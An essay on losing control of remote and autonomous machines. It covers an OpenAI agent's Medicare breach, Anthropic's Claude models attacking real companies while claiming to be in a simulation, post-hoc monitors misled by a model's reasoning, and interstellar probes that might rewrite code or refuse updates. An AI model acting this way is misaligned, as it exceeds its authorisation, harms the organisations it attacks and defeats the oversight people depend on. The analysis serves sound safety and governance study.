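Signal delay hardly mattered when an AI agent breached an Australian government website in June 2026. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages that the government released. Between about four and five in the morning on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent got into a portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent, whose task was to research medical spending, retrieved both public and non-public data.

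OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10. The email sat in a public inbox for almost 36 hours before anyone at the agency saw it, and the agency confirmed the weakness on September 15. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

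OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to email the agency. Signal travel time contributed almost nothing to this delay, since a signal crosses the Pacific in less than a tenth of a second.

A response that began with an email could not have stopped the agent from taking the data, but the same weakness remained open for twelve more weeks to anyone else who found it. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, so the delay may have done little harm in this case. When the government made the breach public, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had nevertheless criticised the company's response.

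Organisational distance delayed Services Australia's discovery of the breach by days. The agency could have saved a few days by reading its inbox sooner, but it depended on OpenAI to learn about the breach at all.

### An old map of Belgrade

Control over a machine can fail before it moves if the people directing it have outdated information about the scene. On May 7, 1999, an American bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The bombs landed where the planners had aimed them. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away, whose position the CIA had worked out incorrectly. Databases of buildings to avoid should have exposed the mistake, but they still listed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996. China has never accepted this explanation.

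If Tenet was right, a faster link to the aircraft would not have helped, because the operators would only have learned sooner that the strike had succeeded. The age of information is the signal delay plus the time since anyone last checked, and the planners' records were about three years old. Checking the target against more databases gave little protection because the databases shared the same outdated address.

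Perseverance's planners also rely on old pictures, but the rover uses its cameras to check the ground before driving over it, whereas the bombs had no sensor that could recognise an embassy.

### Someone else's commands

An opponent can block an operator's link to the system, as both armies do in Ukraine, or take it over. Operators notice a blocked link quickly because the picture disappears, but they can mistake a takeover for a malfunction.

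In early 2000, sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, began to stop, and alarms failed to reach the control room. Engineers first looked for faulty equipment, but Vitek Boden, who had worked for the company that installed the radio control system, was sending the pumps his own commands. He released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks and waterways before police caught him in April.

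The Safety Report's phrase "outside of anyone's control" would not cover a case like this, even if the pumps were replaced by an AI system, because Boden was in control. But only the council had the right to run the pumps, and the fact that a human gave the orders did not help the residents whose parks he polluted.

### More machines than supervisors

Waymo's helpers in San Francisco fell behind when too many cars requested help at once. AI agents can also overload their supervisors by finishing more work than people can check, even if the agents never request help.

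The research organisation METR measures how large a task a model can handle. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to how long the task takes a human. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which this chance is 50 per cent.

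In January 2026, METR (2026) reported that the task-completion time horizons of AI models had grown about sixfold in nine months. A person can give a model with a 16-hour horizon two working days of some kinds of work in a single instruction, with an even chance that the result is right. In May, METR added a notice to its page of regular measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

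In its January note, METR explains that a 16-hour horizon measures the human labour a model can replace, and that models usually finish much faster than people. The figure therefore does not mean that a model can run unsupervised for 16 hours. At five times human speed, a 16-hour task takes just over three hours, so someone who assigned it at noon would have two days' work to check by half past three.

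Suppose she assigns ten such tasks and can check each in a tenth of the time it would take her to do it. Checking them all would take 16 hours. If she worked eight hours a day, she would reach the last result on the third day. If the agent that produced it had made a harmful mistake at one o'clock on the first afternoon, she would not know until that third day. Adding agents increases *t*notice even when every link is instant.

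METR also warns against treating the horizon as a safe limit for delegation. Some tasks need a success rate of 98 per cent or more to be worth automating. Horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. Even within software, failures are uneven. METR examined how an agent running GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours, performed on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A supervisor who knew which tasks were in which group could save much of her checking time, but she can't work that out from the average alone.

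Ordinary work may be harder to delegate than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, managers who rely on the benchmark will delegate work in pieces that are much too large, and supervisors will have more failures to find.

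### A switch that costs too much to use

People can also lose the ability to use an off switch that still works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists passively ceding control among the ways to lose it, along with AI systems gradually gaining economic, cultural and governmental influence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* attributes passive loss of control to competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems' decisions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* considers a gradual loss more likely than a sudden one.

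The hospitals from the earlier example would lose €1 million a day for 60 days, or €60 million, if their foreign AI service stopped. Suppose their doctors begin to suspect that a new version of the model misses tumours. If they are right, leaving it on would do €600 million of harm. Counting only these costs, the hospitals should switch it off if the doctors have more than a 10 per cent chance of being right. A backup ready in five days would cut the cost of switching off to €5 million, so the hospitals should then act on a chance of less than 1 per cent, whereas without the backup they would have to ignore most early warnings.

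Dependence alone is a weak reason to say that people have lost control of a system. Cities can hardly do without electricity, but engineers can isolate and repair one part of a grid while the rest keeps running. An AI service is more worrying when its users can neither correct it while it runs nor manage without it. They may discover this only when they first try to switch it off, because nothing alerts them when the last person who could do the work by hand retires.

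### When a machine departs from its instructions

The AI incidents of 2026 drew public attention to a different way of losing control. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. These figures are running times, unlike METR's horizons.

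The models responded differently to evidence that their surroundings were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed it to attack. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided it was a replica, and stopped when it realised its mistake. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. It published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it from there.

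In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. It revised this view after rerunning the models from various points in the records with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the environment was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify its actions, and to recklessness in pursuing a task.

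These reruns come close to a direct test of the tracking condition, which requires that a system's behaviour would change if the relevant facts changed. Mythos 5 mostly failed this test. Opus 4.7 did better in one respect, attacking significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's good behaviour was partly luck, because it continued the attack in most of its reruns.

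Anthropic found all four incidents by searching its records afterwards. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three, but the search missed some relevant records, and Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January, only in August. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 4,000 working years, so software has to do most of the reading.

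But software that reads a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. Anthropic tested new monitors, which review transcripts after a run, on the records of these incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The company reports that monitors that block actions while a model is working did better, reliably catching such behaviour in tests. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do.

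### Ordinary faults, or signs of worse?

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos sees the incidents mainly as failures of containment. He includes both Anthropic's cases and one in which an OpenAI test agent broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. He thinks the security practices of the past thirty years still decide the outcome. Anthropic agrees that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. It also found that its models never went beyond the exercise they were trying to solve, coordinated with other agents or concealed what they had done.

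Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, takes a much darker view in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. He told the council that agents had launched coordinated cyberattacks, altered answers to hide their cheating and tried to avoid detection. This does not match Anthropic's account of its own four cases, so his warning is based on other incidents. In its brief examining the Hugging Face breach, the panel treats neglected security as the default interpretation, but it is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

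Some evidence suggests that models' behaviour is not simply getting worse. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 exercise in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that their environment was simulated, so the test can't show what they would do in a real one. Anthropic's earlier pre-release tests also gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

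The Safety Report judged in February that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable a loss of control as the report defines it. In every published incident since then, the developer could have switched the system off if it had noticed in time. The incidents therefore don't refute the report's judgment, but they do show that noticing can take months.

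McKerchar convincingly explains how the breaches happened and how companies could have prevented them cheaply. The explanation is less useful for predicting what a model will do the next time a barrier fails, and barriers will fail again because people will keep misconfiguring networks. Isolation is also a poor remedy for many distant systems. A drone or a trading agent has to act on the real world to do its job, so its operators depend much more on how it behaves when nobody is watching.

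Anthropic considers the behaviour it saw unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told a model to carry out a cyberattack. The Medicare breach is evidence against assuming the same of every company's agents, because OpenAI's agent had been assigned to research medical spending, although it lacked the usual safeguards of a public model.

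## Could anyone control a machine in another star system?

In each of the AI incidents that companies disclosed in 2026, the developer could have stopped its agent almost immediately after noticing what it was doing. News from a machine in another star system would take years to arrive, and a stop command would take years more to reach the machine, so nobody could stop it quickly even with constant monitoring.

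Nobody has yet launched a probe to another star. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023) describes one concept, Breakthrough Starshot, which would use a laser to push hundreds or thousands of tiny probes towards the Alpha Centauri system. Alpha Centauri is 4.37 light-years away, and the project's designers aimed for about a fifth of the speed of light. The signal delays on such a mission follow from physics, but any claim about what the machines will be able to do is a forecast, and whether anyone ought to launch them is a value judgement.

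### The last useful recall

Suppose a probe travels at a fraction *b* of light speed and its owners send a recall signal *T* years after launch. If the signal catches up with it *t* years after launch, the probe has covered *bt* light-years by then and the signal has covered *t* − *T*. The two distances are equal, so

*t* = *T*/(1 − *b*).

If *b* is 0.2 and the owners send the signal after 10 years, it reaches the probe 12.5 years after launch, 2.5 light-years from Earth. The probe's acknowledgement takes another 2.5 years, so the owners find out in year 15 whether it obeyed. They also had to decide using old information, because the latest report available in year 10 had left the probe 8.3 years after launch, about four years before their order reached it.

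At this speed, the probe reaches Alpha Centauri after almost 22 years. Its owners must send any recall signal at least 4.37 years before it arrives, so no later than about 17.5 years after launch. The signal needs the same 4.37 years whatever the probe's speed, so the owners of a faster probe have less time to decide on a recall.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Flight time | Last useful recall leaves |
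|---|---|---|
| 1% | 437 years | 433 years after launch |
| 20% | 21.9 years | 17.5 years after launch |
| 50% | 8.7 years | 4.4 years after launch |
| 99% | 4.4 years | 16 days after launch |

The owners of a laser-pushed probe could not recall it, because it has no engine to turn around with. They could at most switch it off or change what it does. Switching off its computer would not slow it down, and even a one-gram probe at a fifth of light speed carries kinetic energy equal to about 440 tonnes of TNT.

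A message to a machine that could brake and stay at Alpha Centauri, plus its reply, would take 8.7 years. By the 2/*p* rule for delay margins, an ordinary controller on Earth could stabilise the machine only if the machine's errors took more than three years to double.

### What a probe would have to decide alone

When something unexpected happens, today's probes usually enter a safe mode and wait for orders. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, rule this out for a probe at another star because of the communication delay. They describe four types of AI probe.

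| Type | Task | What it must decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer | Carry out a science plan written before launch | How to handle faults and surprises, and what to measure first |
| Philosopher | Form and test its own hypotheses | What to study, what to build and perhaps whether to copy itself |
| Founder | Build a habitat, and possibly raise children from embryos or alter a planet | Where people can live, whether the habitat is safe and how to bring up the children |
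| Ambassador | Make contact with extraterrestrial intelligence | Whether to speak, hide, withdraw or destroy itself |

An Explorer is the closest to Perseverance, which follows goals and limits that people have set. The Explorer's designers would know what it was trying to do, but Hein and Baxter expect it to perform badly where the new star system differs from its training data.

A Philosopher could adapt, which makes it harder to constrain. One design Hein and Baxter consider is the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will increase its expected reward. It may even rewrite the function that defines the reward. Hein and Baxter call it an open question how to ensure that such a machine won't do harm. A proof can show only that a change serves the goal as the designers wrote it, and they may have written it badly, as the engineer did with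 the Martian digger's one-metre rule.

People on Earth could keep sending software. Hein and Baxter suggest transmitting an entire new AI at light speed to replace the one on board, which would help if AI on Earth had improved during the flight. But its developers would be working from reports more than four years old, and the new AI would take more than four years to arrive. A machine that can rewrite all its code could also refuse updates by changing the part that accepts them.

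For an Ambassador, they propose a protocol that people debate publicly and agree on before launch. It might forbid the probe from harming the aliens or revealing where Earth is. They also use Löb's theorem, a result in logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, to argue that the probe could not in general prove a more powerful alien AI safe. The caution is sensible, but the theorem doesn't rule out every such proof, because a simple program can check a proof supplied by a much more powerful one.

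All this depends on hardware forecasts. In 2018, Hein and Baxter estimated that a spacecraft with the computing power of a human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tonnes in the 2050s. Starshot's probes would weigh a few grams. Unless computers shrink much faster than they predicted, the probes fast enough to arrive within a human career will be the least able to carry a sophisticated AI.

### Probes that copy themselves

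A probe that could build copies of itself from local rock would make exploration much cheaper, because its owners would pay only for the first one. In the mathematician John von Neumann's design, a self-replicating machine has a set of instructions, a part that copies them and a part that builds what they describe. Any mistake in the instructions can therefore pass to every descendant.

Suppose a probe at Alpha Centauri develops a fault, reports it at once and keeps copying itself, with the population doubling every year. When the correction arrives 8.7 years later, there are about 430 machines. If each has a 99 per cent chance of accepting the correction, the chance that they all do is just over 1 per cent. One machine that did not accept it could rebuild the whole population in another 8.7 years. Some copies might also have left for other stars, so the operators would need to know where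 to aim the signal.

The doubling time is the most important number here. If a probe needed 50 years to build a copy of itself, the correction would arrive long before the copy was finished.

*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) examines several safeguards. On the Moon, people could stop the machines by withholding a material the machines cannot make. This does not work for an interstellar probe, which has to find all its materials where it lands.

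Ellery considers error-correcting memory suitable for interstellar probes. A simple version stores three copies of each bit and takes a majority vote. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a program of a trillion bits would contain about a million errors without the vote and about three with it. With five copies of each bit, even one error would be unlikely.

A probe could also count generations and stop copying itself at a set limit. Ellery takes this idea from telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that get shorter each time a cell divides. Human cells stop after about 50 divisions, but 50 doublings would turn one probe into about a million billion. Designers would need a much lower limit, such as ten doublings, which would allow 1,024 probes. Ellery finds that such counters are vulnerable to runaway copying like that in cancer, where cells rebuild their telomeres and keep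 dividing. A probe with a broken counter would leave more descendants than probes with working ones, and its descendants would inherit the fault.

He is more confident in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), arguing that several layers of error correction together with generation limits can prevent mutations. He rejects an older prediction that self-replicating probes would consume the Galaxy and reach a population of about 10⁴⁷, because extinctions show that replication can end. But a species can die out even if no one had the power to stop it from reproducing.

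The prediction is doubtful for other reasons. Machines cannot travel faster than light, so the volume of space they can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and their numbers cannot keep doubling at a steady rate. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, also expect a replicator to wear out or suffer damage after making a limited number of copies. A runaway in a single star system is easier to imagine, and it would still do serious harm to anyone living there.

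Error correction also doesn't prevent changes that a machine makes on purpose. If a probe learns from experience and revises its goals, the memory will preserve the revised goals as accurately as the original ones. Ellery accepts that the AI must be capable enough to run the probe but constrained enough not to do harm. The more a probe has to improvise, the harder it is to meet both requirements.

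Another possible safeguard is to require a signed permit from Earth for each copy. Copies could then never outnumber permits, and people could stop the copying by sending no more permits, without having to find every machine. Permits already on their way would still arrive for 4.37 years, and a probe that had lost the permit check would not be limited by this system.

No self-replicating probe is close to launch. Hein and Baxter note that existing self-replicating robots assemble copies from ready-made parts. By 2022, Ellery's group had 3D-printed electric motors but had not yet printed working computer components. Marinko is sceptical of the whole idea in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026).

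### A test for interstellar governance

Whoever launches a probe also needs to know who governs it. Haqq-Misra offers a three-part test for comparing proposals and applies it to crewed and uncrewed missions.

The main relevant treaty, the Outer Space Treaty, requires governments to provide "continuing supervision." Haqq-Misra finds it unclear how a government could do this in another star system, and doubts that other states could send anyone to inspect the equipment.

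He looks at precedent on Earth, mainly the treaties on Antarctica, the sea and the Moon. From these he draws three working hypotheses: major spacefaring states will resist any new body with power over them, they will not all accept compulsory sharing of resources, and too few of them will join new space treaties for those treaties to matter. He stresses that all three could be wrong.

The last part is what he calls hard limits. A plan must be technically possible and politically feasible, and it must keep consumption within what the mission can sustain. Only some of these limits are physical. A government may change its mind about a treaty, but it can't make a signal reach Alpha Centauri in less than 4.37 years.

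Haqq-Misra concludes that communication delays "may inevitably require some degree of autonomy for decision-making". This claim is about what will work and doesn't give a probe the right to decide anything. The state of registry could still have final legal authority over a machine that it cannot correct for 8.7 years.

The test separates plausible plans from implausible ones, though it does not produce a pass or a fail. A world agency that commanded every probe from Earth would face resistance from the major powers and would be useless in an emergency. If national governments instead approved each probe's goals before launch, they would need no new treaty or fast link. That plan does better on all three parts of the test, though it would not stop a reckless government from approving a dangerous probe.

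### Bind, let go or stay at home

People who have thought about expansion beyond Earth disagree over whether to permanently set a machine's goals before launch, accept that distant places will govern themselves, or refuse to launch machines that nobody can recall. Each position depends on a forecast and a value judgement as well as physics.

| Position | Physics | Forecast | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
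| Bind the machine's goals before launch | Later orders arrive years late | The goals will survive learning, damage and copying | Founders may decide for a future they cannot see |
| Accept many independent centres of authority | No government can respond quickly across light-years | Distant neighbours will mostly leave each other alone | Self-rule is worth more than unity |
| Do not launch what nobody can recall | After the deadline, no order can arrive in time | Expansion would do more harm than staying | Avoiding catastrophe matters more than the gains from expansion |

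Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, reports Kohler's estimate, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can rule only places that news can travel to or from in about three months. Gottlieb puts the edge of the governable region at about six light-months. The exact limit is debatable, since the English East India Company kept some control over employees six to eight months away. But a message to Alpha Centauri would take more than six times as long as one to the company's most remote posts.

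The philosopher Torres thinks that many independent centres would be a disaster. In Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), Torres argues that settlers in different places will evolve, modify their bodies and develop separate cultures until they no longer understand or trust one another. Each will arm itself for defence, which its neighbours will see as a threat. On Earth, a government can keep the peace between people who distrust each other, but no police force could respond in time across light-years. Deterrence would also fail, because with so many possible attackers, a victim could not tell whom to retaliate against. In a related paper, quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), Torres writes of colonization that "the longer the delay, the better".

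*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković's reply to Torres, argues that interstellar war would rarely be worth fighting. An attacking fleet would face a long, expensive journey and defenders on their home ground, while billions of undefended stars offered the same resources. This is a good answer to the fear of plunder but a weaker one to the fear of a first strike, because a society that attacks to remove a threat need not want anything its neighbour owns. It need not send a fleet either, since a one-tonne probe at a fifth of light speed would carry the energy of about 440 million tonnes of TNT.

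Ćirković also argues that delays of years or decades would be comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people come to live much longer. That comparison is much too generous on Kohler's figures. Ćirković's moral objection is stronger. If diversity leads to war, then diversity on Earth is dangerous too, and Torres's argument would justify suppressing it everywhere, which Ćirković considers worse than the risk of war.

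The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes the best-known case against space colonization in his 2020 book *Dark Skies*. As Gottlieb summarises it, Deudney expects colonization to bring new kinds of war, asteroids turned into weapons, weaker controls on dangerous technology, a greater risk of totalitarian rule, descendants who become alien to us, and hazards nobody has yet imagined. He wants humanity to give up such projects. Crawford (2022), reviewing the book, reports that Deudney has in mind a delay of at least several centuries.

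Crawford accepts the danger but would rather address it with a federal government that includes space colonies from the start. He measures distance by communication time, as Deudney does, and argues that the Solar System is now much smaller than the thirteen American states were in 1787. He is right about the Solar System, where a radio signal reaches Neptune in about four hours, but the argument does not extend to the stars. In *Dark Skies* (2023), Bayesian Investor complains that Deudney gives little support for his prediction that restraint would turn out better.

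Staying at home has drawbacks too. Gottlieb describes the argument that distant settlements would be insurance against a catastrophe on Earth, since it might not reach them. He notes that a hostile AI would probably be an exception, because it might attack the settlements as well. Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, considers colonization the best hope for long-term survival but warns that its harms could outweigh all the benefits.

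Most of this debate concerns human settlement, and its conclusions do not apply to every probe. Deudney himself wants more space science, according to Crawford. Even after the last recall, an Explorer that cannot copy itself could do little damage if it stayed clear of planets, while a Founder that can move asteroids could do a great deal. Judging each launch by how much harm the machine could do once nobody can reach it makes more sense than banning every irrevocable launch.

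There is a good case for waiting to launch the dangerous kinds, because people who wait can still launch later. But waiting prevents the danger only if every potential launcher waits. If ten states could each build a dangerous probe, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe and launching it, the chance of at least one launch would be about 40 per cent. An agreement not to launch would have to include all of these states, and on Haqq-Misra's reading of precedent they would be unlikely to sign one.

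### May founders bind those they can never consult?

In September 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that every law should expire after 19 years, when most of the adults who had made it would be dead. Under his rule, the instructions on a probe travelling at a fifth of light speed would expire almost three years before it arrived. Madison replied that the living inherit what the dead built, so they can fairly inherit some of the obligations that came with it.

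If the probe has no interests, its founders do not wrong it by fixing its goals, just as Wood does not wrong his thermostat by setting it. If it does have interests, they have made a mind that would have to wait years for a reply to its objections. In *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation*, Crawford (2014) asks what rights and responsibilities an intelligent probe would have, and whether the independence of distant colonies should be sacrosanct, but leaves both questions open.

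The case of children is harder. Hein and Baxter ask whether it would be right to imprint a religion or a political creed on children whom a Founder raises from embryos. Parents and teachers everywhere pass on values, and a machine that tried not to would still shape the children by how it treated them. But a child on Earth can meet people who disagree with her parents. These children would know only what the machine told them, and they would wait 8.7 years for an answer to any question they sent to Earth.

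Madison's argument gives the founders some claim on the children, who would owe their habitat and their lives to the project, but it doesn't justify rules that the children can never repeal. The Outer Space Treaty gives the registering state jurisdiction over a space object's "personnel", and it's unclear whether that word covers people born there. The founders could design the machine to hand over its authority once the children were grown, as a guardian does.

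Founders can more easily justify binding their successors with a prohibition than with a purpose. If they forbid a machine to alter a planet, people who later live there can lift the ban, but if the founders order the machine to alter it, restoring the planet may be impossible. If a probe will never have inhabitants, only people on Earth could lift the ban, relying on reports more than four years old.
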